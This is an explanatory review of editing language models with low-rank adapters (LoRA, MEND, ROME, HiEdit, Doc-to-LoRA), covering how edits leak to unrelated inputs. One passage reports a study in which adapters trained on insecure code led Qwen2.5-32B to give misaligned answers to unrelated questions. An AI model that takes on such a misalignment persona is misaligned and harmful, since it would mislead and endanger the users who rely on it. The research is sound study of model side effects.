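# Editing language models with low-rank adapters generated for each request, and their side effects

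## What a low-rank edit is and what it means for it to stay local

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. The people who run a model may want to update outdated facts, teach it a new document, or change how it behaves. More training can do this, but for a large model it is slow and expensive, and it tends to cause unwanted changes. Model editing aims to make one specific change at low cost and leave everything else alone. One family of methods adds a small correction, called a low-rank adapter, to the weights, which otherwise stay as they were. In recent versions, a second neural network generates the adapter on demand from a piece of text.

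The hard part of editing a model is leaving its other behavior unchanged. An adapter takes few numbers to store, but that doesn't guarantee that its effects are small, as a few lines of algebra show.

### The update and its size

Most of a model's weights are in matrices. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns multiplies an input vector x of k numbers to give an output vector Wx of d numbers. The vector x is the model's internal representation of the text at that point, computed from the user's words through several earlier steps. A large model applies hundreds of these matrices, with other operations in between, to produce each word.

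Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W untouched and training a second matrix of the same shape to add to it. (The name is short for low-rank adaptation.) The second matrix is a product BA. A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. The layer then computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

The adapter's rank, r, is the maximum number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. With rank one, every change lies along a single line, and only its size and sign vary. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. A constant, α/r, also multiplies the product, but it can be folded into B without affecting what follows.

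An adapter holds r × (d + k) numbers, far fewer than the d × k in the full matrix when r is small. In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, with 175 billion parameters, each attention matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter for one of them has 98,304. With rank-4 adapters on two matrices in every layer, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and a hundred customised versions fitted in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Even rank 1 did well on the two tasks where they varied the rank. On WikiSQL, which tests turning plain-English questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave a new language as a likely exception.

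Researchers call W frozen because training the adapter never changes its stored numbers. But the edited model computes with W + BA, so its answers can differ a great deal from those of the model with W alone.

### Requests, and the life of an edit

Every edit starts from a request, the input that specifies what should change. In older editing work, this is usually a question with its corrected answer. The running example in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) pairs "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), by the same five researchers, allowed any utterance that describes the desired behaviour, such as a topic (jazz) with a sentiment (positive). *vSFT* (2026) lists task descriptions, documents, code repositories and agent skills among the texts that researchers have since turned into adapters,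 and adds to that list a supervisor's spoken-style feedback to an agent mid-task.

The network that turns a text into an adapter is a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is the weights of another network. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write it as a function H from a text c to adapter matrices, so that the model runs with its frozen weights plus H(c). They train H by context distillation: the adapted model, without the document, should give the answers that the frozen model gives with the document in its prompt. Once H is trained, a new document requires one forward pass, which takes less than a second. The result is a generated adapter, whereas a fixed adapter is trained by gradient descent on a set of examples and then used unchanged for every input. Adapters can now be generated for large models too. *Internalizer* (2026) does this for DeepSeek v4 Flash,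 which has 284 billion parameters, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens (word pieces).

Adding BA into W does not slow the model down, but it makes it hard to use different adapters for questions in the same batch. Keeping BA separate allows a different adapter for each question but adds some delay. While the adapter is in place, the model can answer without the request in its prompt, which is the purpose of the edit. To remove the edit, the operator subtracts BA from W if it was added in, or stops computing it if it was kept separate. With a hypernetwork, the operator can also delete the adapter, keep the text it was generated from, and regenerate the weights when they are needed, an advantage that *vSFT* stresses.

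No step in this cycle compares an incoming question with the request. Unless someone adds such a step, the model applies the adapter to every question it receives while the adapter is installed.

### When an edit counts as a success

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* sets three conditions for an edit. The edited model must give the new answer to the question in the request (reliability) and to rewordings of it, such as "Who is the UK PM?" (generality). It must also behave as before on unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for (locality).

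*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If an edit makes Boris Johnson prime minister, its scope includes "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May holds the office, although neither is a rewording of the request and neither has "Boris Johnson" as its answer. Inputs near the boundary of the scope are difficult. If an edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner looks almost identical to the request but is out of scope, so an editor that has learned only to react to ship-class questions will get it wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the right scope may be unknown or ambiguous. For example, a request for enthusiasm about jazz may or may not extend to the blues. The boundary is fairly clear for a corrected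 fact but hard to draw at all for a twenty-page document or a change of manner.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure locality. Mitchell and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after the edit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses the share of predictions on out-of-scope inputs that stay the same. This measure is less strict, since a model's confidence in its answer can fall from 90% to 60% without the answer changing. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) notes that exact formalisms vary but gives much the same three conditions. All of these definitions compare the edited model with the original model rather than with the correct answers, so a wrong answer that the edit leaves unchanged counts as local.

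### A second meaning of the word

Some requests ask the model to revise a text, such as by fixing a function or correcting a paragraph's grammar. For these requests, "local" can mean that the rest of the text stays unchanged. *HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) aims for this kind of locality, and generates an adapter from both the instruction and the passage it applies to. Its test scores cover only the spans that should change, so even within that passage, a high score does not show that the rest stayed the same.

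In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) directly measured how much models change beyond what a repair needs. They planted one or two small bugs in working solutions to 400 short Python problems, so they knew the smallest possible repair in advance. Their main measure is the size of the model's patch minus the size of that smallest repair, each as a normalised count of changed code tokens. In one example, changing a single line was enough to pass all the tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted sixty. The average excess across 50 model settings was 0.195. When the prompt also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average fell to 0.131 and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

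That experiment didn't edit any weights, which is a good reason to distinguish preserving the surrounding text from locality. Preserving the surrounding text is a property of one output, while locality, in the sense that matters for editing a model, is a property of the model's behaviour across all inputs outside the scope. A test of one is therefore no evidence about the other. A model can rewrite far too much of a function without any change to its answers about football, and an adapter could make a correct one-word revision but, if left installed, make those answers worse.

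### What the update does to an unrelated input

The equation for the adapted layer already contains the answer. Subtract the original output Wx from the new output, and what remains is the change:

change = BAx = B(Ax).

A first reduces the k numbers of the input x to r numbers, and B then expands those into a change in the output. The change is zero only if Ax lies in the null space of B, the set of vectors that B sends to zero. When the r columns of B are independent, as they normally are in an adapter that uses its full rank, that set contains only zero, so the layer's output stays the same only if Ax = 0.

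For example, consider a layer with three inputs and two outputs, whose rank-one adapter is made up of the row A = (1, 0, 0) and the column B = (0, 2). The input for the edited question is (1, 0, 0).

| Input x | Ax | Change B(Ax) | Share of the target's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the target | 1 | (0, 2) | 100% |
| (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), unrelated | 0.3 | (0, 0.6) | 30% |
| (0, 0.9, 0.3), unrelated | 0 | (0, 0) | 0% |
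| (1, 5, 5), unrelated | 1 | (0, 2) | 100% |

The input (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) is at an angle of about 72 degrees to the target, yet it still receives 30% of the target's change. The input in the last row has little in common with the target apart from its first number, but it receives the same change as the target because A uses only that number. *SOS-LoRA* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) states more generally that an adapter's contribution depends on the input only through this one low-dimensional projection, so any two inputs with the same projection get the same change.

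Low rank therefore limits the directions in which the output can move, but not which inputs are affected or how large the change is. Every change in the table lies along the second output because B's only column points in that direction. The edit has no effect only on inputs whose first number is exactly zero. Those inputs form a plane, and almost every point in a three-dimensional space lies off it. Multiplying B by a hundred makes every change a hundred times larger but leaves the rank at one.

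*LoRAtorio* (2025), a method for combining adapters in image generators, correctly argues that an adapter has a negligible effect on inputs nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the rows of A. If unrelated questions produced random vectors, the leak would hardly matter, because two random directions among 12,288 dimensions typically overlap by less than 1%. But the vectors inside a language model are far from random. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 they occupy a compact region well away from the origin. At GPT-2's last layer, the average vector for a token type is only about 0.3 times as far from the region's centre as the centre is from zero. Vectors for unrelated words thus point partly the same way, and a row of A with any component along that shared direction will pass some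 of the update to nearly everything. This last step is an inference, since the measurement involved no adapters. *LoRAtorio*'s own experiments also give some reason for caution, because merging every available adapter into the image model, relevant or not, gave an average score of 27.2 for how well pictures matched their prompts, compared with 35.9 when the method weighted the adapters by relevance.

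For edits of single facts there is a closer measurement. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, studied a widely used rank-one update whose formula follows directly from the fact to be changed. Write k_e for the layer's input on the edited fact, k_j for its input on some other fact, and C for a matrix that records how the layer's inputs vary together. The other fact then receives this share of the edited fact's change:

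p = (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀk_j / (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀk_e.

The row (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ corresponds to A, so p is Ax for the unrelated input divided by Ax for the target, the same ratio that was 0.3 in the worked example. It is zero only when the two inputs are orthogonal after a rescaling that evens out their spread. Hu and colleagues examined models from six families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, and found overlap in every layer of every model. The distribution has a tall peak near zero and heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely overlap and a few overlap strongly. The overlap was weaker in larger models. An edit of this kind should therefore leave most other facts nearly unchanged but strongly affect a few, which a small random sample of unrelated questions could easily miss.

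A change in a layer's output doesn't always change the model's answer. Later layers may shrink the change or amplify it, and the most likely word may stay the same even when the probabilities shift. The algebra shows that an edit can change the layer's output for unrelated inputs, but experiments are needed to measure how much this affects the model's answers.

A low rank does not guarantee that an edit stays local. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained fixed adapters on programming answers that contained security holes, then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. On Qwen2.5-32B, with 800 answers per rank, an AI judge marked 10.4% of answers as both coherent and misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a very low rank leaves too little room to build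 a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already had. The 7B and 14B versions of the same model stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the experiment does not show that lower rank is generally worse, only that it is not always safer.

The overlap is useful as well as harmful, because generality depends on it. "Who is the UK PM?" produces a different vector from "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and the edit reaches the rewording only because Ax is well away from zero for both. Ideally, Ax would be large across the whole scope and zero everywhere outside it, but a single linear map can achieve this only to the extent that the model's representations already separate the two. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if a model stores more features than it has dimensions, in nearly orthogonal directions,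 then no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general. Under the same assumption, the number of edits a model can absorb before locality breaks down grows only with the square root of the dimension. The result depends on that assumption, and the paper exempts models whose training separates the features.

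## Computing an edit from the model's error on one example

When a request pairs a question with its correct answer, an editor can run the question through the model, measure the error in the model's answer, and use that error to calculate how to change each weight. Ordinary training does this over many examples. With only one, the model tends to overfit, so researchers have looked for ways to turn the error into a better update.

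### The gradient for one token already has rank one

Training lowers a loss L, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Take one linear layer that turns an input x into an output z = Wx for a single token. Backpropagation, the standard way of tracing a loss back through a network, yields a vector δ with one entry per output. Each entry gives the rate at which L changes with that output. The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, in proportion to input j. Hence

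∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j, or for the whole matrix, ∇L = δxᵀ.

A column times a row is an outer product, which always has rank one. With x = (1, 0, 2) and δ = (0.5, −1), the gradient δxᵀ has rows (0.5, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −2), both multiples of x. One step of gradient descent with step size α therefore adds a rank-one adapter with B = −αδ and A = xᵀ. As the previous section showed, this adapter changes the output for any other input x′ by −αδ(xᵀx′), so the edit's effect on x′ is proportional to the dot product of x and x′. Real edits involve several tokens, each with its own outer product, and Mitchell and colleagues put the rank of the sum at around 10 or even 100.

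### MEND: a network that rewrites the gradient

MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, keeps this form but replaces the two vectors with better ones. A small network takes in x and δ and returns new vectors x̃ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

W̃ = W − αδ̃x̃ᵀ.

The factoring makes the method practical. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, even a single-layer network that read the full gradient and returned a rank-one update would need two trillion weights. MEND's network takes in 20,000 numbers and outputs 20,000, and its own weight matrices are also low-rank. The network initially returns its inputs unchanged, so training begins from the ordinary gradient step. With random starting weights instead, the success rate on a small text-generation model fell from 86% to 27%.

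To train the editor, Mitchell and colleagues used a question q with a desired answer y, a rewording q′, and an unrelated input u drawn at random. The desired answers only had to be plausible, so one example moves Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace to Addis Ababa. The editor computes an edit from q and y, and then training adjusts the editor's weights (never the language model's) to lower

loss = 0.1 × [−log p_edited(y | q′)] + KL(p_original(· | u) ‖ p_edited(· | u)).

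The first term rewards the model for giving the new answer to the rewording, which the editor was not given, so an edit that works only for the exact wording of q scores badly. An edit could satisfy this term alone by making the model answer "Boris Johnson" to every input. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, prevents that by penalising any shift in the model's probabilities on the unrelated input. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues computed the divergence only at the tokens of a stored answer, because comparing all possible answers would take too long.

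This penalty applies only while the editor is being trained. When someone later requests an edit, MEND computes it from that question and answer alone, without testing it on unrelated inputs. Training therefore makes edits more likely to be local but doesn't guarantee that any particular edit will be.

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time and raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.031. Fine-tuning on the single example succeeded 80% of the time and raised perplexity by 0.125. Adding a divergence penalty to the fine-tuning cut its success rate to 36%.

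Some edits also changed the model's answers about similar facts. After an edit that named Opel as the maker of the Astra, a T5 model still correctly named the makers of the Mustang and the Wrangler, but it attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. Editing another copy to name Michael Jackson as the artist who recorded *Thriller* also made it credit him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*. Mitchell and colleagues think these errors arose because the unrelated inputs used in training were drawn at random, and so were rarely close enough to the edit to train the editor to leave similar facts unchanged.

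### ROME: solving for the edit directly

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, a method that needs no trained editor. To find where a model recalls a fact, they added noise to the subject of sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered the probability of the right completion by 18.6 percentage points on average in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single internal vector, in a middle layer at the subject's last token, recovered up to 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed most of the effect there, so ROME edits one matrix in one of them.

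ROME treats the weight matrix it edits as a memory that maps keys (its inputs) to values (its outputs). The key k_e for the edited subject is the average input at the subject's last token when various random texts precede it. ROME uses gradient descent to find the value v_e, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to what they were before the edit, so that changing Pierre Curie's profession, for example, does not change his basic identity in the model.

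What remains is to change W so that it sends k_e to v_e and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. Put the other keys in the columns of a matrix K, and let C = KKᵀ. If W is already the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, the task is to find the update with the smallest total squared effect on K. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ, where Λ = (v_e − Wk_e) / (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀk_e.

This is again a column times a row, but A is now (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ instead of the plain gradient's k_eᵀ. C is large in directions that many inputs share, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks those directions and leaves the ones that distinguish the edited subject.

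Suppose that k_e = (2, 1) and that C is diagonal with entries 16 and 1, so the first direction is the more common one. The plain gradient changes the output for the input (2, 0), which shares only the common direction with k_e, by 80% as much as the output for k_e. With C⁻¹, the update's row becomes (0.125, 1), and this share falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. But for the input (0, 1), which shares only the distinctive direction, the share rises from 20% to 80%. This can happen because the formula minimises the total disturbance, and such inputs are rare in the sample used to compute C. The formula doesn't limit the disturbance to any one fact, which fits the uneven overlap that *Knowledge in Superposition* found.

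ROME's C is estimated from ordinary text, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives a sample size of 100,000. C is uncentred, so the average input contributes to it. The offset shared by hidden vectors for unrelated words should therefore be among the directions that the inverse of C suppresses most.

To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each comes with questions about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true and should not change. The table gives results on GPT-2 XL for 7,500 edits, each tested separately. Each score is the share of cases in which the desired answer is more probable than the alternative.

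| Editor | New answer | New answer, reworded | Neighbours keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME lost under three points on the neighbours, while MEND lost forty. After an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the MEND-edited model also gave medicine as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan. In zsRE, an older question-answering set, the unrelated questions are chosen at random. Accuracy on them was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards for all seven methods. Meng and colleagues concluded that random questions are poor at detecting damage, which mostly affects related subjects.

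ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's landmark. The edit is also recognisable afterwards, since *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the update's rank-one structure to identify the edited layer.

### From one edit to thousands

MEND makes several edits at once by adding up their updates. On a small question-answering model, that took its success rate from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, attribute the loss to large updates that partly cancel each other. Their editor, MALMEN, first computes the output change d_j that each edit wants for its own input u_j. It then finds one update S that comes as close as possible to delivering all of them. With the inputs as columns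 of U and the wanted changes as columns of D,

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where λ keeps the inverse stable. For 512 edits to GPT-2, this raised success from 52.2% with simple addition to 99.7%. On GPT-J, 8,192 simultaneous edits reached 99.7%, or 92.8% on rewordings, and the experiments went up to 16,384.

The inverse resembles ROME's, but it resolves conflicts among the edits, because UUᵀ is computed from the inputs being edited. A divergence penalty like MEND's still protects the model's behavior on other inputs. The combined update is no longer low-rank, since its rank can grow with the number of edited tokens.

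Batching doesn't help when corrections arrive over months, as they usually do. Tan and colleagues point out that an editor trained on one frozen model overfits to that model's current state and needs retraining after a few edits. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) presents RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train the editor on whole sequences of edits. The editor receives a reward after each step, and training maximises the sum of these rewards. According to *UltraEdit* (2025), the reward covers the new fact, unrelated information, earlier edits and the size of the update. RLEdit applies an edit the same way MEND does, by collecting the gradient, passing it through the editor and adding the result to the weights.

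### HiEdit: choosing which layers to change

RLEdit changes the same set of matrices for every fact. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, suspected that this does needless damage, because different facts may depend on different layers. They added a much smaller network that reads the vectors x and δ from every candidate matrix, scores each matrix, and passes only the K highest-scoring ones to the editor. On Llama-3-8B this selector has 4.76 million parameters, about 3% as many as the editor.

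The selector's reward is the reward for editing the chosen matrices minus the reward for editing all the candidates, so it is positive only when leaving some out gives a better result. A variant compares against a random choice of K matrices instead. The candidates come from a range that worked well for RLEdit. There are 12 or 18 of them, depending on the model and dataset, and K is half that number. The "only half of the layers" that *HiEdit* reports changing refers to half of these candidates.

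The editor's loss, like MEND's, includes a penalty for divergence on unrelated inputs, but it compares the model just after each edit with the model just before it, rather than with the original model. The model could therefore drift slowly from the original over thousands of edits while each penalty term stays small.

Wang and colleagues made 8,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using facts from zsRE and CounterFact. Each cell below gives the success rate on the edited questions, then the locality score, both as percentages. AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that stored knowledge doesn't use, and DAFNet is another editor built for sequences of edits.

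| Method | Llama, zsRE | Gemma, zsRE | Llama, CounterFact | Gemma, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.6 / 38.6 | 32.8 / 39.5 | 7.2 / 89.8 | 8.2 / 88.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.2 / 2.0 | 35.4 / 30.5 | 65.2 / 44.0 | 60.1 / 52.3 |
| ROME | 3.3 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 59.3 / 48.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 12.3 | 7.7 / 7.5 | 27.3 / 70.2 |
| MALMEN | 5.1 / 0.7 | 9.3 / 12.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 86.9 |
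| DAFNet | 21.2 / 21.2 | 23.0 / 28.3 | 29.6 / 68.4 | 10.2 / 86.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 / 3.9 | 15.8 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 48.5 | 38.2 / 66.5 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 / 42.7 | 69.1 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 44.8 | 55.5 / 46.3 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 / 48.4 | 82.1 / 32.4 | 66.5 / 45.7 | 64.1 / 43.6 |

Three more baselines (MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT) never exceeded 33% success. Wang and colleagues also scored the first 500 edits separately to see whether they still worked. On zsRE, HiEdit retained 75.2% on Llama and 68.7% on Gemma, compared with 70.7% and 57.7% for RLEdit.

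The comparison with MEND, MALMEN and ROME mostly shows that methods designed for a single round of edits break down over thousands of permanent ones. RLEdit is the fair comparison, and HiEdit's lead over it depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 9.02% in success and 11.60% in locality, but the scores in their table reproduce these figures only if one takes the better of HiEdit's two variants each time. On Llama, success rose by less than one percentage point on either dataset. On Gemma with CounterFact, HiEdit's main version had lower locality than RLEdit. AlphaEdit beat HiEdit on both success and locality for Llama with CounterFact, though it retained fewer of the first 500 edits (47.4% against 58.2%).

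The locality scores also need care, because they count correct answers rather than unchanged ones. On zsRE, HiEdit raised Llama's score on unrelated questions from 38.6% to 48.4%, so the edits changed the model's behaviour outside their scope, in this case for the better. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that edits may have helped their T5 model in a similar way, by giving it extra practice at answering questions.

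Results were much worse on CounterFact, which includes neighbouring subjects. On Llama, the share of neighbours that kept their old answer fell from 89.8% to 45.7%, below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the two answers. When Wang and colleagues required the model's top choice to be correct, accuracy on neighbours fell from 21.7% to 10.8%, and only 31.7% of the edits succeeded.

Does the selector find the right layers, or does it help simply to edit fewer? Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama and zsRE by choosing K matrices at random, with a MEND-style editor. But the HiEdit scores they set beside these controls match their results for a MALMEN-style editor. With the MEND style throughout, the locality scores were:

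| Matrices edited | Locality score |
|---|---|
| All candidates (RLEdit) | 27.0% |
| Random half, at editing time only | 30.3% |
| Random half, in training and editing | 33.6% |
| Half chosen by the selector (HiEdit) | 41.8% |
| Half with the largest gradients | 23.3% |

Editing a random half of the matrices thus accounts for roughly 45% of the improvement over RLEdit, and the learned choice accounts for the rest. Choosing the matrices with the largest gradients was worse than editing them all, so gradient size is a poor guide to where to edit. In a comparison of only 32 questions, the selector's choices varied with the subject, favouring layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for disease. But in a larger sample of 2,000, it picked layer 13 over 88% of the time.

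An edited model can also have a high success score and still generate poor text. After 2,000 edits with HiEdit, the model was asked who built the USS Leedstown. It gave the right company, then repeated the name until the output ended.

### A correct answer and a backward pass

All of these editors need someone to state the correct answer, because without it there is no loss and hence no δ. A corrected fact includes that answer, but a long report or a request to be more concise does not, unless someone first turns it into questions with answers or picks a passage for the model to reproduce. ROME also requires identifying which words name the subject.

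They also need a backward pass through the model, which requires access to its weights and enough memory to hold intermediate results. This isn't necessarily slow. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* timed MEND at 98 seconds for 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, compared with about four seconds for each ROME edit, which runs 20 optimisation steps to find v_e. But the gradient depends on the model's current weights, so an editor can't compute the update from the request alone.

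The gradient indicates which weights contributed to the error, while a text-based generator has to learn that connection. An early editor called KnowledgeEditor read the question and answer as text and used them to rescale the gradient. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests on models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, it succeeded on at most 4% of edits. They suspected that translating text directly into weights contributed to the difficulty, as did the editor's restriction to rank-one adjustments.

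## Generating an adapter from the text of a request

A hypernetwork that works from text needs a correct answer and a backward pass only during training. It can be hard to train because its output is so large. A rank-8 adapter for every weight matrix in an eight-billion-parameter model has about 22 million numbers, and they have to work together. KnowledgeEditor, for example, did poorly on large models. More recent designs start from a pretrained model's representation of the text, and the largest ones are trained on millions of documents.

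### Two precursors

Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system from the same group as Doc-to-LoRA, generates an adapter from a short description of a task. According to *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it condenses the description into a single vector. It then runs one small multilayer perceptron (MLP, a few matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function in between) once for each piece of the adapter, and joins the pieces. Reusing the MLP keeps the generator small. But all the information about the text has to fit in the MLP's small input, and the MLP computes each piece independently of the others. Liu and colleagues think this design is enough to change a model's style or bring out an ability it already has, but not to supply new facts. Text-to-LoRA failed to convey the content of whole documents when tested by Charakorn and colleagues, though they blame its narrow training data rather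 than its architecture.

Generative Adapter, which Chen, Fang and colleagues presented the same year, takes whole passages as input. At each layer it multiplies every token's vector h by its own transpose and adds up the results to get Σhhᵀ. This is the same kind of sum as ROME's C, but over one passage instead of a large sample of text. It then multiplies the sum by learned matrices on both sides and normalises the result to produce an adapter. Each weight matrix needs its own set of these learned matrices, and Liu and colleagues estimate that covering the whole model would take about as many parameters as the model itself has. Generative Adapter therefore changes only one matrix per layer, at the output of the attention block (the part of a layer that lets each token draw on the others).

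### HyperEdit: one vector in, one factor out

In HyperEdit, which Zeng and colleagues presented in December 2025, a request consists of an instruction and a passage to revise. Both stay in the model's prompt while it writes the revised passage, so the adapter doesn't need to store them. It only has to adjust how the model carries out this particular revision. HyperEdit builds and applies the adapter in four steps:

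1. A frozen sentence encoder turns the instruction and the passage together into a single vector c.
2. A small recurrent network, called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), steps through the weight matrices in order. At matrix l it combines c with its own state from the previous matrix: h_l = GRU(c, h_(l−1)).
3. Each matrix has a learned table with r numbers for each of the matrix's inputs. HyperEdit appends h_l to every row of the table, normalises the rows, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a learned matrix. The result is the factor A.
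4. The layer combines A with B, which Zeng and colleagues train together with the generator and then leave the same for every request.

This adds very few learned parameters to an ordinary adapter. The learned matrix in step 3 has 320 entries when the rank is 8 and the state has 32 numbers.

HyperEdit can move the output of a given matrix in only eight directions, the same eight for every instruction, because B sets these directions.

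The request also has limited control over A. Step 3 ends in a single matrix multiplication, so without the normalisation, h_l would add the same eight numbers to every row. Only the normalisation lets the request's effect differ from one input to another.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the generated factors vary in practice by comparing A across 80 requests, 20 each from program code, LaTeX, Wikipedia text and specialised computer languages. They measured the size of A at each layer and found that the resulting profiles were 1.49 times as similar within a domain as between domains. So the generated adapter varies with the kind of text in the request. This comparison does not show whether two different instructions for the same kind of text get meaningfully different adapters.

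HyperEdit's training loss has an extra term for changed words. In a typical revision most of the passage stays as it was, so a model can get a low loss just by copying. Zeng and colleagues align the original with the correct revision, mark every token that is new or replaced, and minimise

loss = L_all + L_changed.

L_all is the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct revision. L_changed averages the same quantity over the marked tokens alone. Suppose a revision has 100 tokens, five of them marked, and L_all is an average over all 100. An unmarked token has a weight of 0.01, and a marked one has 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. The five marked tokens together have slightly more weight than the other 95.

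This term encourages the model to get the requested change right, and in the ablation it accounted for most of HyperEdit's gain. Zeng and colleagues present it as a way to prevent over-editing, but it reduces the share of the total loss that comes from copying the rest of the passage. It also doesn't cover pure deletions, which leave no token in the revised text to mark.

### Context distillation

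If the document will not be in the prompt later, the adapter has to carry its content, and training needs some standard for whether it has done so. Context distillation uses the model itself as the standard: a student copy, which gets only a question x, learns to match a teacher copy that also gets the document c. For each token of an answer y, the aim is to

minimise KL( p_teacher(y | x, c) ‖ p_student(y | x) ).

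For example, suppose a document gives the year a bridge opened, and there are only two possible answers. With the document, the teacher gives the correct year a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.2, the divergence is 1.15. If training raises the student's probability to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

Training a student to match a teacher's output probabilities requires no human-written answers, since the teacher generates them. The student also learns the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative, which the answers alone would not show. But it copies the teacher's mistakes too. The teacher is the model given the document, and its answers may differ from the document's content.

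A student that practises on a single question may learn only that question's answer. Ordinary context distillation therefore generates many questions about the document and trains on all of them, which takes minutes of gradient descent for each new document. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a hypernetwork H once, on many documents, to produce the update that such training would have found. For a frozen model with weights θ, the loss for one document and one question is

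J = KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_(θ + H(c))(y | x) ).

Training averages J over documents and their questions and changes only the weights of H. As with MEND, the gradient passes through the frozen model to reach the network that produced the update.

Charakorn and colleagues tested whether the divergence is worth using by training another version to predict the next word of each answer, without the teacher's full probabilities. Halfway through training, the distilled version scored 0.819 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and the next-word version scored 0.763. These scores are fractions of the model's open-book score, which it gets with the passage in its prompt.

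They also generated the adapter from the question and left the passage in the prompt, so the model had to answer a question that appeared nowhere in its input. Neither version had been trained to do this. The answers contained 38.5% of the correct words with distillation and 23.5% with next-word prediction. After full training, the distilled version reached 58.7%, though its answers were very wordy. The generator had learned something more general than storing facts from documents.

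### Doc-to-LoRA: from activations to factors

The main version of Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, adapts Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The frozen model encodes a document by processing it once, which gives a vector for every token at every layer. The generator then works on one layer at a time, using the vectors that enter that layer.

The number of token vectors depends on the document's length, but the adapter always has the same shape. Doc-to-LoRA handles this with cross-attention. It compares each of eight learned query vectors with every token's vector to get a set of weights, then uses those weights to average information from the tokens. This produces eight averages whatever the document's length. After eight rounds of this, an output stage for that layer turns each of the eight results into one row of A and one column of B. Each query therefore contributes one rank-one update,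 and the sum of these updates is the rank-8 adapter.

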